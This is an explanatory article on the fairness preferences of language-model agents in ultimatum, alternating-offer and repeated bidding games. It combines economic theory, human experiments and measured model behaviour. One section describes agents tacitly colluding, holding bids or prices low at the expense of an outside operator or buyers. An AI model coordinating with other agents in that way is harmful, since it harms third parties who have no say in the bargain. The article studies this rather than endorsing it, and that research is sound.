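# Fairness preferences of language-model agents in repeated bargaining, and their effect on cooperation and collusion

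## What does it mean for a language-model agent to have a fairness preference?

A language-model agent is a language model that receives the rules and history of a game as text and returns a move each round. Researchers have had such agents divide sums of money with one another and with people. The agents often propose a near-equal split, though the shares vary considerably between models. Economists call this pattern in people a fairness preference, and the games they devised to study it are now used to test language models. The question has some practical importance because vendors of generative AI already supply designs for merchant agents that connect to a shop's pricing system and prepare price changes for a human operator to approve (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026, *How language model agents reshape price competition*).

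### How a language model bargains

The researcher writes a prompt, the text the model replies to. The prompt states the rules, assigns the model a role and, in games with several rounds, reports what has happened so far. The model's reply contains an offer or an answer to one. An ordinary program extracts the move from the reply, computes what each side earns and, if another round follows, adds the result to the next prompt.

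In *How Does AI Distribute the Pie?*, Araujo and Uhlig (2026) tested six models this way. One of their prompts gave the model $10 to divide between itself and another AI model and asked how much it proposed and why. The prompt explained that both would receive the proposed amounts if the other model accepted and nothing if it declined. A system prompt required a rationale, an amount to keep and an amount to distribute. Araujo and Uhlig discarded replies whose two amounts did not add up to the total, and they reset the model's context before each of 50 repetitions so that no run could influence the next. The prompt in *Interpreting and Steering LLM Agents for Social Simulations* (2026) puts the model on the other side of the bargain. A participant with 100 tokens offers the model some of them, and the model can only accept or reject.

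Games with simultaneous moves need a program to collect them. In *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026) ran each agent, a copy of Google's Gemini Pro, in an isolated session, so no agent could see another's prompt or reasoning. Each round, a coordinating program asked every agent for its move, waited for all the moves, then computed the outcome and reported it to the agents. Researchers call it self-play when copies of one model play each other.

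### The basic games

In a bargain, the parties divide a surplus, which is the total gain that an agreement creates. If a seller would accept as little as $60 for a bicycle and a buyer would pay up to $100, the surplus is $40, and the price determines how much of it each gets. In most experiments, the surplus is a fixed sum that the experimenter provides.

In the **ultimatum game**, one player, the proposer, suggests how to divide a sum of money, and the other, the responder, accepts or rejects the division. If the responder rejects it, both get nothing. If the proposer offers $3 out of $10 and the responder accepts, the proposer keeps $7. Güth and Kocher (2013), in *More than Thirty Years of Ultimatum Bargaining Experiments*, set out the standard prediction for players who care only about their own money. The responder would accept any positive amount because it is better than nothing, and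 the proposer would foresee this, so would offer the smallest positive amount possible.

That outcome is one of many Nash equilibria, which are sets of actions from which no player gains by changing only its own action. Suppose the responder refuses anything below $4 and the proposer offers exactly $4. A lower offer would earn the proposer nothing, a higher one would waste money, and the responder can do no better than accept. Güth and Kocher point out that any division can be an equilibrium in this way. Theorists arrive at the tiny offer by adding the condition that no player relies on a threat it would not carry out. The threat to refuse anything below $4 fails this condition, because a self-interested responder offered $1 would take it. An equal split is much weaker evidence against self-interest than the refusal of a positive sum, because self-interested players could also reach an equal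 split in equilibrium.

**Alternating offers** let the responder who refuses make a counter-offer, but delay costs something. The discount factor, written δ, is how much a payoff in the next round counts relative to the same payoff now; at δ = 0.67, a dollar next round is worth 67 cents today. Let x be the share that the player whose turn it is to propose can secure. A responder who refuses becomes the proposer one round later and gets x then, which is worth δx now, so it will accept δx today. The proposer keeps the rest:

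x = 1 − δx, and so x = 1/(1 + δ).

When two self-interested players bargain with no limit on the number of rounds and δ = 0.67 for both, the first mover gets 60 per cent (Zwick and Mak, *Gaming with Fairness*).

In **repeated play**, the same players meet over several rounds, collect their payoffs each round and can react to what the others did before. Some experiments repeat the ultimatum game, as *Modeling Earth-Scale Human-Like Societies with One Billion Agents* (2025) does over ten rounds with 300 pairs of agents. The bidding game of Yao and colleagues shows more clearly what repetition can change. Two agents bid for one unit of network capacity, which each values at 2. Each pays its bid and receives a share of the capacity equal to its share of the total bids. In the Nash equilibrium of a single round, both bid 0.5, and each gets half the capacity, worth 1, and nets 0.5. If both bid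 0.1, each still gets half and nets 0.9. But the best reply to a bid of 0.1 is about 0.35, which nets about 1.206, so the low bids are not stable in a single round.

Now let the agents meet indefinitely, and suppose that one raised bid sends both back to 0.5 for good. Breaking away earns 1.206 once and 0.5 in every later round, against 0.9 in every round for an agent that holds its bid down. Holding down pays if

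0.9/(1 − δ) ≥ 1.206 + 0.5δ/(1 − δ),

that is, if δ is at least about 0.43. Patience can thus support low bids between entirely selfish agents. It can support a great many other outcomes too, and Bichler and colleagues stress that the theory of repeated games establishes which outcomes are possible without predicting which one a given pair of agents will reach. A last round that everyone knows about removes the argument, since there is no future left to protect in that round, nor, by the same reasoning, in the one before it. People often cooperate in such finite games anyway until close to the end, as Güth and Kocher observe.

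### What people do

Human proposers in the ultimatum game typically offer 40 to 50 per cent, and half is the most common offer. According to Güth and Kocher, responders almost always accept offers of that size, but acceptance falls quickly towards zero for offers below 20 per cent. *Cultural Differences in Ultimatum Game Experiments* (Oosterbeek, Sloof and Van De Kuilen, 2004) pooled 75 results from 37 papers and found that proposers offered 40 per cent on average and responders rejected 16 per cent of offers. When the sum was larger, proposers offered a smaller share and responders rejected less often. The pattern does not obviously fade with experience. In one experiment that Güth and Kocher describe, people played 100 rounds with changing partners and moved rapidly to equal shares.

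These figures apply when the players are dividing money that neither side has earned. When Güth and a colleague auctioned the two roles, proposers paid about twice as much as responders, equal splits almost disappeared, and responders got around a third of the money. The division that a player treats as fair, its target ratio, had apparently moved from 1:1 towards the ratio of what the two sides had paid.

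The source of a bargaining advantage also affects whether people bargain fairly. Zwick and Mak describe an experiment in which two players with different discount factors made alternating offers over 60 Israeli shekels. Theory predicted that the first mover would get 91 per cent when more patient than the other player and 18 per cent when less patient. The actual final offers ran in the opposite order, and a model of equal monetary payoffs fitted them well. In a companion experiment, delay cost each player a fixed sum per round, 0.1 shekels for one and 2.5 for the other. The player with the lower cost took nearly everything, as theory predicts. Zwick and Mak conclude that the same person may bargain selfishly or fairly depending on the context. A language model that offers 45 per cent in the ultimatum game therefore resembles people in that game, but it would be rash to infer more than that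 from the offer.

### Preference, and what can pass for it

Economists use "preference" for a compact description of a player's choices that also predicts further choices. The term implies nothing about feelings, so it can be applied to software. For example, a single threshold describes a responder that refuses $1 and $2 out of $10 but accepts $3 or more. *Decision and Gender Biases in Large Language Models* (2025) repeats each configuration 100 times to find the lowest offer that a model accepts more than half of the time, then converts that switching point into a number for how strongly the model avoids getting less than the other player. This number counts as a preference if it also predicts what the same model does with other sums and in other games.

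Regular behaviour alone does not establish a fairness preference. Araujo and Uhlig fitted an equation that relates offers to the stake, the type of proposer and the type of responder, with all their interactions. It accounted for more than 80 per cent of the variation in offers for four of their six models, but only 29 per cent for GPT-5 mini and 14 per cent for Mistral 7B. Most of the models therefore behaved consistently within the sixteen experimental conditions. However, the equation is hardly compact, since it uses eight coefficients to describe those conditions. They also fitted it to the same choices it describes, so it does not show how the models would behave in other conditions.

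A generous offer can also come from fear of rejection. If a proposer dividing $10 believes that an offer of $4 will certainly be accepted and an offer of $2 has a 40% chance, it expects to keep $6 with the first and an average of $3.20 with the second, so a purely self-interested proposer would offer $4. The usual check is to compare the ultimatum game with the dictator game, in which one player divides the money and the other has no veto. Forsythe, Horowitz and colleagues found in *Fairness in simple bargaining experiments* that the results of the two games differ significantly when people play for real money, and concluded that fairness by itself cannot explain what proposers do. Fear of provoking a rejection does not fully explain it either. Güth and Kocher describe a version in which the responder must answer without seeing the offer, so a low offer cannot provoke a refusal. Proposers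 in that version gave less than in the ultimatum game but more than in the dictator game.

The suspicion that fair offers are strategic is strong for language models, because in many of the rationales that Araujo and Uhlig collected, the model treats rejection as the main danger and mentions fairness as a way to get its offer accepted. Araujo and Uhlig also warn that a stated rationale does not reliably show how the model chose its offer. Responders' choices give clearer evidence, because a player that turns down money in a single-round game has no later rejection to fear.

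Imitation is harder to rule out. Researchers have published on the ultimatum game for four decades, and a model may have learned the usual answer along with the rules. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) raises this possibility for the way induced emotions shift models' rejections, because the human findings are probably well represented in the training data. Araujo and Uhlig consider a "Parrot Mode", in which models copy the experimental literature, and judge from the models' rationales that it plays little or no role. Given their own warning about rationales, that judgement is weak evidence.

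People may rely on conventions too. In an experiment by Ken Binmore and colleagues that Zwick and Mak discuss, subjects first played against robots programmed to favour a particular division. They kept to that division when they began playing one another, then drifted to an equilibrium of the game they were playing. Whatever its origin, a habit counts as a preference in the behavioural sense if it persists when the wording changes, the numbers are unfamiliar or the game is unlikely to have appeared in the model's training text.

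Finally, an agent may act fairly because its prompt asked it to. *Interpreting and Steering LLM Agents for Social Simulations* compares agents given neutral descriptions with agents given a fairness-focused persona. Equal splits from the second group would mainly show that the model follows instructions. Less obvious wording matters too. *Benevolent Dictators?* (2025) reports a strong tendency towards fairness in the dictator game, but also a significant effect of the system prompt. In the bidding game, Yao and colleagues told the agents that lower bids on both sides would leave everyone better off, and advised them to signal an intent to cooperate. Agents instructed instead to maximise only their current-round payoff moved to the Nash equilibrium. Habits that come from training, unlike those prompted behaviours, carry over from one game to the next. A claim about a model's preference therefore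 needs choices that stay consistent across several neutral prompts.

### Cooperation and tacit collusion

Players cooperate when they keep to strategies that earn them more in total than the one-round Nash equilibrium, even though at least one of them could gain for a round by deviating. Tacit collusion is coordination, without an agreement or messages, that raises the players' profits at the expense of others in the market. Suppose two sellers offer an identical good that costs each of them $1, and buyers choose the cheaper shop. In a single round, each seller gains by undercutting the other until the price is close to $1. If both instead keep the price at $3 every round, they are cooperating with each other, and buyers pay about $2 more per unit. Bichler and colleagues study prices of this kind but avoid the word "collusion" because of its meaning in competition law. The economic definition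 does not determine whether anyone has broken the law.

Cooperation and collusion can involve identical conduct by the players, but collusion harms an outsider, meaning someone the bargain affects who has no say in it. In the bidding game, the network operator collects the bids. When both agents lower their bids from 0.5 to 0.1, their combined gain rises from 1.0 to 1.8 and the operator's revenue falls from 1.0 to 0.2, so the agents gain exactly what the operator loses. Yao and colleagues define the social optimum as the highest sum of the agents' own payoffs, which excludes the operator. Suppose instead that the agents competed by standing in a queue, and each bid were time spent waiting, which benefits nobody. The agents' moves and payoffs would be the same, but their restraint would harm no one. An experimenter therefore has to measure what happens to the outsider, as well as the agents'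 moves and payoffs, to distinguish the two situations.

Bargainers who are fair to each other may not be fair to an outsider. Güth and Kocher describe an experiment in which a human proposer divided money among three people: the proposer, a responder who could accept or refuse the division, and a third person who could do neither. Neither the proposer nor the responder seemed to care much about the third person, although a later experiment with newspaper readers found some concern.

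## How does caring about ratios differ from caring about gaps?

A responder who turns down $2 out of $10 may object to ending up $6 behind the proposer or to getting only a fifth of the money. Both objections lead to the same refusal in a single ultimatum game, but they can lead to different choices once the players hold money from earlier rounds, as they usually do in repeated bargaining.

### The two formulas

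Economists usually describe a dislike of gaps with a formula by Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt. Fehr and Schmidt (1999), in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation*, start from a player's own payoff, then subtract something for being behind and something for being ahead. For player i, facing player j, utility is

Uᵢ = xᵢ − α · max(xⱼ − xᵢ, 0) − β · max(xᵢ − xⱼ, 0),

where xᵢ and xⱼ are the two payoffs. The envy parameter, α, is the weight on any shortfall, and the guilt parameter, β, is the weight on any lead. A player with β = 0.5 who is ahead is indifferent between keeping a dollar and giving it to the other player, because the gift costs $1 and narrows the gap by $2. A player with α = 4 who is behind would pay $1 to cut the other's payoff by $1.25. Fehr and Schmidt keep β below 1, since a player with β = 1 would burn a dollar just to reduce its lead, and they set no upper limit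 on α.

They also assume that β is no larger than α. This assumption is based on human evidence, chiefly a study by Loewenstein, Thompson and Bazerman in which people disliked being behind more than being ahead. Software need not share this pattern. *Decision and Gender Biases in Large Language Models* estimates a larger β than α for Google's Gemma-7B, at about 0.542 and 0.454 respectively.

The formula uses straight lines for convenience. It implies that a dictator gives half if β is above 0.5 and nothing if β is below 0.5, but about 60 per cent of the dictators in the experiment by Forsythe and colleagues gave something in between. Fehr and Schmidt point out that replacing the straight line for the dislike of being ahead with a curve would fix this.

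The main alternative replaces the gap with a share. Ockenfels and Bolton (2000), in *ERC*, assume that people care about their own payoff and their relative standing. In their model, utility depends on two quantities,

Uᵢ = Uᵢ(xᵢ, σᵢ), with σᵢ = xᵢ / (sum of all players' payoffs).

In a handbook chapter, *Experimental Evidence and New Theories*, Fehr and Schmidt spell out the conditions on this function. At a given share, more money never makes the player worse off. At a given amount of money, utility is highest when the share is 1/N, which is one half for two players. The exact shape is left open. One simple function that meets the conditions is

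U = x − k(½ − σ)²,

where k is the weight on unequal shares. An older formula, which Bolton proposed in 1991, uses the ratio xᵢ/xⱼ directly, and in that version a player who is ahead does not care about the other at all.

With three or more players, the two models also differ over whom a player compares itself with. The Fehr–Schmidt model compares a player with each of the others in turn, and the Bolton–Ockenfels model compares it with the group average. Charness and Rabin let one person choose between payoffs of (575, 575, 575) and (900, 300, 600), where the last figure was the chooser's own. The chooser gets one third of the total either way, so the Bolton–Ockenfels model implies that everyone takes the 600, yet 54 per cent took the 575. This result is evidence against comparison with the group average, but it doesn't show whether people compare by subtracting or by dividing.

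### Two meanings of "ratio-based"

"Ratio-based fairness" can refer to how a player measures departures from a fair division, or to which division the player considers fair. The Bolton–Ockenfels model uses a ratio to measure departures, but its fair division is an equal split (1:1).

In laboratory experiments, the natural target is a 1:1 split. Fehr and Schmidt justify it by noting that subjects enter as equals, know nothing about each other and get their roles at random. Agents in a business setting may have reasons to choose a different target. Suppose one agent put $60 into a joint purchase and another put in $40, and the purchase earns a $10 profit. Both may consider $6 and $4 the fair division. If the larger contributor then receives only $5, it can measure the shortfall as a gap ($1) or as a ratio (one sixth of its fair share). An experimenter who sees agents repeatedly settle at 6:4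 can infer their target, but not whether they measure shortfalls as gaps or ratios.

Another possible target depends on how much each side could gain at most. Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky proposed this rule in 1975. Let dᵢ be what player i gets if there is no agreement, and let mᵢ be the most it could get from any agreement that leaves the other player no worse off than without one. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution is the division that wastes nothing and satisfies

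(x₁ − d₁)/(x₂ − d₂) = (m₁ − d₁)/(m₂ − d₂).

Suppose two agents must share 100 hours of server time, and both get nothing if they fail to agree. One could use all 100 hours, but the other has work for only 50. The solution divides the hours in proportion to these maximum gains, so the agents get about 67 and 33 hours. An agent aiming at equality would propose 50 each. In the usual ultimatum game, either player could in principle get the whole sum, so their maximum gains are equal and both targets are an even split.

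### Why a larger surplus does not settle it

Raising the stakes may seem to be a way to tell the two measures apart. If the surplus grows from $10 to $1,000 and the proposer offers the same share, the gap becomes a hundred times larger while the ratio stays the same. A responder that requires the same minimum share at both stakes then seems to care about ratios.

That inference is wrong. Let P be the surplus and s the share offered to the responder. Accepting an unequal offer gives the responder sP and leaves it (1 − 2s)P behind. Refusing gives both players nothing. A responder with Fehr–Schmidt preferences therefore accepts if

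sP − α(1 − 2s)P ≥ 0, that is, if s ≥ α/(1 + 2α).

The lowest acceptable share does not depend on P. At α = 0.6 it is about 27 per cent, so the responder refuses anything below $2.73 out of $10 and anything below $272.73 out of $1,000. The largest gap it accepts grows from about $4.55 to about $455. The larger gap bothers it more, but the money it would give up by refusing grows in the same proportion.

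A share-based responder's minimum acceptable share can stay the same or fall as the surplus grows, because the same share brings more money while refusing still brings none. With the example function above and k = 30, it falls from about 23 per cent of $10 to less than 1 per cent of $1,000. Oosterbeek and colleagues found that people become somewhat more accepting at higher stakes, but this does not settle whether they care about shares or gaps. A gap-averse responder whose annoyance grows more slowly than the gap would also accept smaller shares of larger sums, and a share-based responder could keep a steady threshold if extra money soon stops mattering to it. An experimenter who does not know the curvature in advance can therefore fit either model to either result.

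### Two tests that separate the measures

Both tests start with a responder known to refuse an 8:2 split ($8 for the proposer and $2 for itself) in the ordinary ultimatum game.

**Reduced payoffs.** In this variant, which Fehr and Schmidt credit to the economist Colin Camerer, a refusal does not wipe out the payoffs but cuts both to a tenth. Refusing 8:2 leaves the proposer with $0.80 and the responder with $0.20. For a gap-averse responder:

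- accepting is worth 2 − 6α;
- refusing is worth 0.2 − 0.6α.

Refusing is better if 5.4α > 1.8, which means α > 1/3. The cut-off is the same in the ordinary game, where the responder compares 2 − 6α with zero, so a gap-averse responder that refuses 8:2 in one game should refuse it in the other.

A purely share-based responder gets 20 per cent of the total whether it accepts or refuses, so it accepts because $2 is more than $0.20, however large its k. Refusing in the ordinary game and then accepting in this one suggests share-based preferences. Acceptance in this game alone is weak evidence, because a selfish responder would accept in both.

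A refusal here could also be a punishment. By giving up $1.80, the responder takes $7.20 from a proposer who treated it badly. Fehr and Schmidt describe an ultimatum experiment by Blount in which responders demanded more when the proposer had chosen the offer than when a random device had. Some refused unequal offers even from the random device, so the proposer's intentions don't fully explain the refusals. To measure a dislike of unequal outcomes, an experimenter should tell the agent that chance produced the offer.

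Suppose both players already have $100, which they keep whatever happens. Accepting 8:2 leaves them with $108 and $102, and refusing leaves them with $100 each. The gap after accepting is still $6, so a gap-averse responder compares 102 − 6α with 100 and again refuses if α exceeds 1/3. Neilson proved a general version of this result, which Fehr and Schmidt report. A player's utility can be written as one term for its own money plus another for its differences from the others if and only if adding the same amount to everyone's payoff never changes its preferences.

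The holdings matter to a share-based responder because they lower the ratio of the two payoffs from 4:1 to 108:102, or about 1.06:1, and raise the responder's share from 20 to 48.6 per cent. Under the example function, it refuses the ordinary 8:2 offer if k is above about 22, but with the holdings it refuses only if k is above 9,800.

Unlike the reduced-payoff test, this test works only if the responder counts the $100. A share-based agent that considers only the $10 being divided will refuse as before, and the experimenter will mistake it for a gap-averse one. The prompt should therefore make clear that the holdings count toward the same final payoff as the $10.

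Shares are also unreliable when total payoffs are close to zero. Fehr and Schmidt consider a dictator who can give money to the other player or take it, with payoffs that always sum to zero. The Bolton–Ockenfels model treats every outcome of this game as an equal split, so it implies that all dictators take as much as they can. The gap between the payoffs is still well defined. The problem with shares affects experiments in which agents can lose money, for example by bidding more for a resource than it is worth to them.

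### Per-round fairness and running totals

Repeated play gives agents prior holdings. After twenty equal splits of $10, each agent has earned $100, so an 8:2 offer in round 21 reproduces the prior-holdings test. An agent that judges shares on running totals will tolerate this offer, although it would have refused it in the first round. As earnings grow, any given unequal offer matters less to the agent.

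A gap-averse agent that keeps running totals does not soften in this way. If it is level with the other player or behind, the old gap remains whether the agent accepts or refuses, so it doesn't affect the choice, and the agent's minimum share is still α/(1 + 2α). If the agent is ahead by at least as much as the other player would gain on it under the new offer, it accepts any positive amount, because the offer brings it money and reduces its lead.

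The difference between judging each round and judging the total is clearest when the agents take turns getting the larger share. Suppose agent A gets $8 and agent B gets $2 in the first round, and the second round reverses this. Each agent is $6 ahead once and $6 behind once. If it judges each round separately, its total utility in the Fehr–Schmidt formula is 10 − 6α − 6β, or 5.2 at α = 0.6 and β = 0.2. If it judges the final totals of $10 each, its utility is 10, the same as from two equal splits.

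In the second round, A is the responder and B offers it $2 out of $10. If A judges the round by itself, it refuses whenever α exceeds 1/3. If A uses running totals, the low offer makes up for B's smaller total from the first round. Accepting brings both to $10, and refusing leaves them at 8:2, which A values at 8 − 6β, so A accepts at any permitted β.

Together, these situations distinguish four kinds of agent. For the table, we assume that each refuses an 8:2 split in a single ordinary round, with α = 0.6 for the gap-averse agents and k = 30 for the share-based ones.

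| Agent | 8:2 offer, refusal leaves a tenth | 8:2 offer after twenty equal rounds | Offer of $2 out of $10 after receiving $8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap-averse, judges each round | Refuses | Refuses | Refuses |
| Gap-averse, judges running totals | Refuses | Refuses | Accepts |
| Share-based, judges each round | Accepts | Refuses | Refuses |
| Share-based, judges running totals | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts |

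No two rows are the same, so an experimenter can in principle identify an agent's type by presenting it with all three situations. Each should come in a round the agent knows is the last, because otherwise it may refuse an offer to get better ones later. Slembeck had people play twenty rounds of the ultimatum game, with either a fixed partner or a new one each round. *A simple experimental test of the Coase conjecture* (Fanning and Kloosterman, 2017) recounts that average offers in Slembeck's experiment were close to an equal split in both conditions, but people with a fixed partner refused significantly more often. Part of what looks like a stronger dislike of inequality in repeated play may therefore be bargaining tactics.

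The original models do not specify the period over which payoffs are compared. Fehr and Schmidt concede that their model cannot explain how play changes over time and is meant for the stable patterns that emerge after several rounds. Experiments must determine which version fits a given agent.

### How experience changes what people accept

*What Makes a Price Fair?* (Herz and Taubinsky, 2016) provides the most direct human evidence on how past experience affects fairness preferences. It reports three experiments with 444 subjects. Players divided 100 chips, each worth three times as much to the proposer as to the responder. They traded in a market for the first 15 periods. In one version, two proposers competed for one responder and had to offer most of the surplus. In the other, two responders competed for one proposer, who kept most of it. Everyone then played 15 periods of a one-to-one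 ultimatum game, in which responders stated the lowest offer they would accept.

Responders who came from the favourable market initially demanded 36 per cent more than those from the unfavourable one, and about half of that difference remained after the 15 periods. A Fehr–Schmidt responder with a fixed α and a fixed 1:1 target would have shown no difference.

Running totals do not explain it either. Responders from the favourable market demanded more, even though they had earned well at the proposers' expense. Had they counted those earnings, they should have been content with less. Their idea of a fair share had apparently moved towards what they were used to, although Herz and Taubinsky also allow that experience may instead change how much weight people give to fairness relative to money. Depending on the explanation, they estimate that the market a person had come from changed the fair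 share, or the sensitivity to unfairness, by about 50 per cent.

Two further experiments separated the influence of past earnings from that of observation. In one, proposers and responders swapped roles after the market phase. In the other, everyone also saw the average offers and acceptance rates in both kinds of market. Herz and Taubinsky attribute 50 to 75 per cent of the effect to observation and the rest to personal earnings. Language-model agents receive their history as text, so a prompt that lists past prices could shift an agent's target even if the agent earned nothing from those prices. The human result is only a reason to test this.

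Theorists have modelled how such shifts might affect negotiations. In *Repeated bargaining with reference dependent preferences* (2011), players judge outcomes against reference points that fall after a refusal. If one player's reference point is above a certain threshold, disagreement is unavoidable in the equilibrium studied there. In *Time-varying fairness concerns delay and disagreement in bargaining* (2018), players instead care less about fairness as a deadline approaches. Even players whose ideas of a fair share are compatible may then fail to agree at once, because an offer that the other side resents now may be acceptable later, so a player can gain by waiting. An experimenter would get a different estimate of α from the early rounds of such a negotiation than from the late ones, even if the target ratio stayed the same.

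When risk is involved, fairness also depends on when it is judged, because a division can be fair before a lottery and very unequal after it. In *Fairness and risk in ultimatum bargaining*, Hyndman and Walker (2022) had people bargain over lottery tickets for a single prize. Proposers offered a significantly smaller percentage of the tickets than of an equivalent sum of money, while responders demanded a larger percentage. The responders' behaviour is consistent with disliking risk and caring about the final outcome, in which one player gets the prize and the other gets nothing. Hyndman's *Dynamic fairness in repeated bargaining with risk* (2023) extends the subject to repeated play.

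### When chips are worth more to one side

When chips are worth more to one player than the other, an agent must choose between fairness targets that normally coincide. If 100 chips are worth $3 each to the proposer and $1 each to the responder, equal payoffs require 25 chips for the proposer and 75 for the responder, which gives both $75. Splitting the chips equally gives the proposer $150 and the responder $50. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which keeps payoffs in the same ratio as the players' maximum gains ($300 and $100), also gives each player 50 chips.

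People appear to recognise both targets. Fanning and Kloosterman describe an experiment by Roth and Malouf in which pairs had 12 minutes to agree on how to divide the probability of winning a prize that was worth three times as much to one player as to the other. The players could exchange messages and make proposals at any time. Agreements clustered at a 50 per cent chance for each player and at a 75 per cent chance for the player with the smaller prize.

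Unequal values also reveal a motive that neither formula includes, the wish to maximise the combined payoff. Andreoni and Miller gave dictators tokens that were worth different amounts to the two players. According to Fehr and Schmidt, about 30 per cent of the dictators equalised the money, almost half kept nearly everything, and 20 per cent behaved as if they wanted the largest total, whoever received it. Experimenters cannot identify this last group when every token is worth the same to both players, because all divisions then have the same total.

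It also matters whether a refusal ends the game. In ultimatum games where chips were worth three times as much to proposers, Kagel, Kim and Moser found offers far from equal payoffs and frequent disagreement. Fanning and Kloosterman had 236 University of Virginia students play either an ultimatum game or a game of unlimited length, in which the proposer keeps making offers until the responder accepts one and the chips lose 5 per cent of their value each round. In the long game, average first offers, minimum acceptable offers and payoffs were all within 9 per cent of an equal division of the money, even when chips were worth different amounts to the two players. With these unequal chips, responders earned 52 per cent more than in the ultimatum game and proposers earned 28 per cent less.

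Fanning and Kloosterman explain how people could behave more fairly in the longer game even if most of them care only about money. Suppose a few responders refuse anything less than an equal payoff. When a responder refuses a low offer, the proposer should think it more likely that she faces one of them, and raise her next offer. Selfish responders can foresee this, so they refuse low offers too. If the players are patient enough, the proposer offers a nearly equal payoff almost immediately.

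In theory, any positive proportion of such fair-minded responders is sufficient in the long game. A single ultimatum game requires many more. Let e_P and e_R be the value of a chip to the proposer and the responder. If selfish responders accept anything, a selfish proposer offers an equal payoff only when the proportion of fair-minded responders exceeds

e_P / (e_P + e_R),

which is one half with equal chips and three quarters when chips are worth three times as much to the proposer. An agent's near-equal agreements may thus reflect what it believes about others, with no preference for fairness of its own.

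### Equal division between selfish players

Self-interested players can reach near-equal agreements without believing that any of them are fair. In the alternating-offers game, which Ariel Rubinstein solved in 1982, the first proposer gets a share of 1/(1 + δ) when both players have the same discount factor δ. That share is 52.6 per cent at δ = 0.9 and 50.3 per cent at δ = 0.99. Patient players lose little by waiting one round, so the advantage of going first almost disappears.

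This result does not depend on the size of the surplus. If the same two players bargain over a new surplus in each round, and each bargain follows Rubinstein's logic, they will divide $10 and $10,000 in the same proportions. An experimenter would see a stable ratio close to 1:1 even though neither player cares about fairness.

Changing δ for both players helps only if it becomes low. A fair-minded first proposer still aims at half when δ = 0.3, while Rubinstein's takes 77 per cent. Giving the players different discount factors is more informative. If the first proposer has δ₁ and the other player has δ₂, the first proposer's share becomes

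(1 − δ₂)/(1 − δ₁δ₂).

The first proposer's equilibrium share is 71 per cent when δ₁ = 0.9 and δ₂ = 0.8, and 36 per cent when the values are swapped. An agent that aims at equality should stay near one half in both cases. Zwick and Mak's shekel experiment was a test of this kind, and a model of equal payoffs fitted people's offers well.

Giving the players chips of unequal value provides another, partial check. Tripling what a chip is worth to one player does not change any choice a self-interested player makes, so patient self-interested players still divide the chips about equally. An agent that wants equal money hands over about 75 of the 100 chips when its own are worth three times as much. An agent that follows the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule keeps 50, but so would a patient self-interested agent, and separating the two again requires a difference in patience.

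## How is fairness measured in language models, and what do single-round tests show?

Researchers have tested language models mostly in single-round games, where players cannot reward generosity or punish greed in a later round. Experimenters can record what a model offers, the lowest offer it accepts, and what it gives when the other player has no veto. They can then fit envy and guilt parameters to these choices, or ask the model for its reasons. These measures often give conflicting results for the same model, because each also reflects something besides fairness.

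### Offers in the ultimatum game

Offers are the easiest measure to collect, but a generous offer can reflect a preference for fairness, an attempt to avoid rejection, or both. Araujo and Uhlig collected offers at four stakes, from $10 to $10,000. The model either played for itself or advised a human user, and it faced either a person or another AI model. They used separate prompts to elicit the lowest share the model would accept as a responder.

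| Model | Average offer (% of the total) | Average lowest acceptable share (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 7.5 | 0.2 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 23.2 | 11.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (32B version) | 33.1 | 16.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44.1 | 10.0 |
| Mistral 7B | 62.3 | 46.7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 67.9 | 36.3 |

Araujo and Uhlig describe three types of behaviour. In "Spock mode", named after the logical character in *Star Trek*, a model offers little and accepts little. In "human mode", it offers about half and refuses low offers. In "altruistic mode", it gives away considerably more than half.

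The same model can switch between these modes. In one regression, Llama 3.3 70B offers about 92 per cent of $10 to another AI when it plays for itself, and about 20 per cent when it advises a human. Facing a person instead of an AI raised DeepSeek's offers by 27 percentage points and lowered Gemma's by 24. Each tenfold increase in the stake lowered the offers of four models by 5 to 13 points, raised Gemma's by about 6 and made no significant difference to GPT-5 mini's. A model's average offer therefore depends heavily on the conditions tested.

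No Fehr–Schmidt parameters can explain an offer above half. Such an offer costs the proposer money and leaves it with less than the responder, and no responder with Fehr–Schmidt preferences demands more than half. Some of the largest offers may come from models misreading the prompt, which gives them $10 "to distribute". A model may enter the whole $10 as the amount to distribute and appear to give everything away. But misreading cannot explain every offer above half, because Mistral advised one user to keep $1 and give $9 to the other side to get the offer accepted.

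Araujo and Uhlig also calculated how much of the attainable payoff each proposer gave up. They assumed that a human responder accepts 25 per cent or more, and that an AI responder has the same threshold as the model making the offer. A proposer that offers a human half therefore gives up a third of the attainable payoff, because it keeps 50 per cent when it could have kept 75. If it offers 10 per cent, it gives up the whole payoff, because the human rejects the offer. When playing for itself against another AI, Llama 3.3 70B gave up 96 per cent of the attainable payoff, and GPT-5 mini gave up 8 per cent. Against a human, GPT-5 mini gave up 60 per cent.

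Araujo and Uhlig conclude that the models do not try to maximise their expected payoff, and suspect that training for helpfulness is partly responsible. However, their measure, forgone payoff, counts both offering too much and offering too little. Llama lost money by giving nearly all of it away, while GPT-5 mini lost it against humans mainly by offering less than the assumed threshold of 25 per cent. A large forgone payoff therefore does not by itself show generosity, and its size depends on the assumed threshold.

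### The lowest accepted offer

The lowest offer a model accepts is a cleaner measure than the offer it makes, because a responder doesn't risk rejection. By this measure, several of the six models show little aversion to getting less than the other player. Llama 3.3 70B offered 44 per cent on average but would accept 10 per cent. The lowest accepted offer doesn't measure guilt, the aversion to getting more than the other player, because a model that accepts 10 per cent may still be averse to keeping 90 per cent.

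Experimenters find a model's threshold, the lowest offer it will accept, in two ways. Araujo and Uhlig asked for it directly, which is quick, but the model then states a policy instead of deciding on an actual offer. *Interpreting and Steering LLM Agents for Social Simulations* instead has the model accept or reject one particular offer. A single acceptance shows only that the threshold is no higher than that offer, so the experimenter has to repeat the question with other amounts.

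The interpretation of α also depends on the units used. *Decision and Gender Biases in Large Language Models* reports an α of about 0.454 for Gemma-7B, an older and smaller Google model than Gemma 3. The pies ranged from 2 to 10 units and offers had to be whole numbers. Gemma-7B's lowest accepted offer was close to 1, so it accepted almost any positive offer.

Let N be the size of the pie. A Fehr–Schmidt responder that accepts 1 unit ends up N − 2 units behind, so it accepts if

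1 − α(N − 2) ≥ 0, that is, if α ≤ 1/(N − 2).

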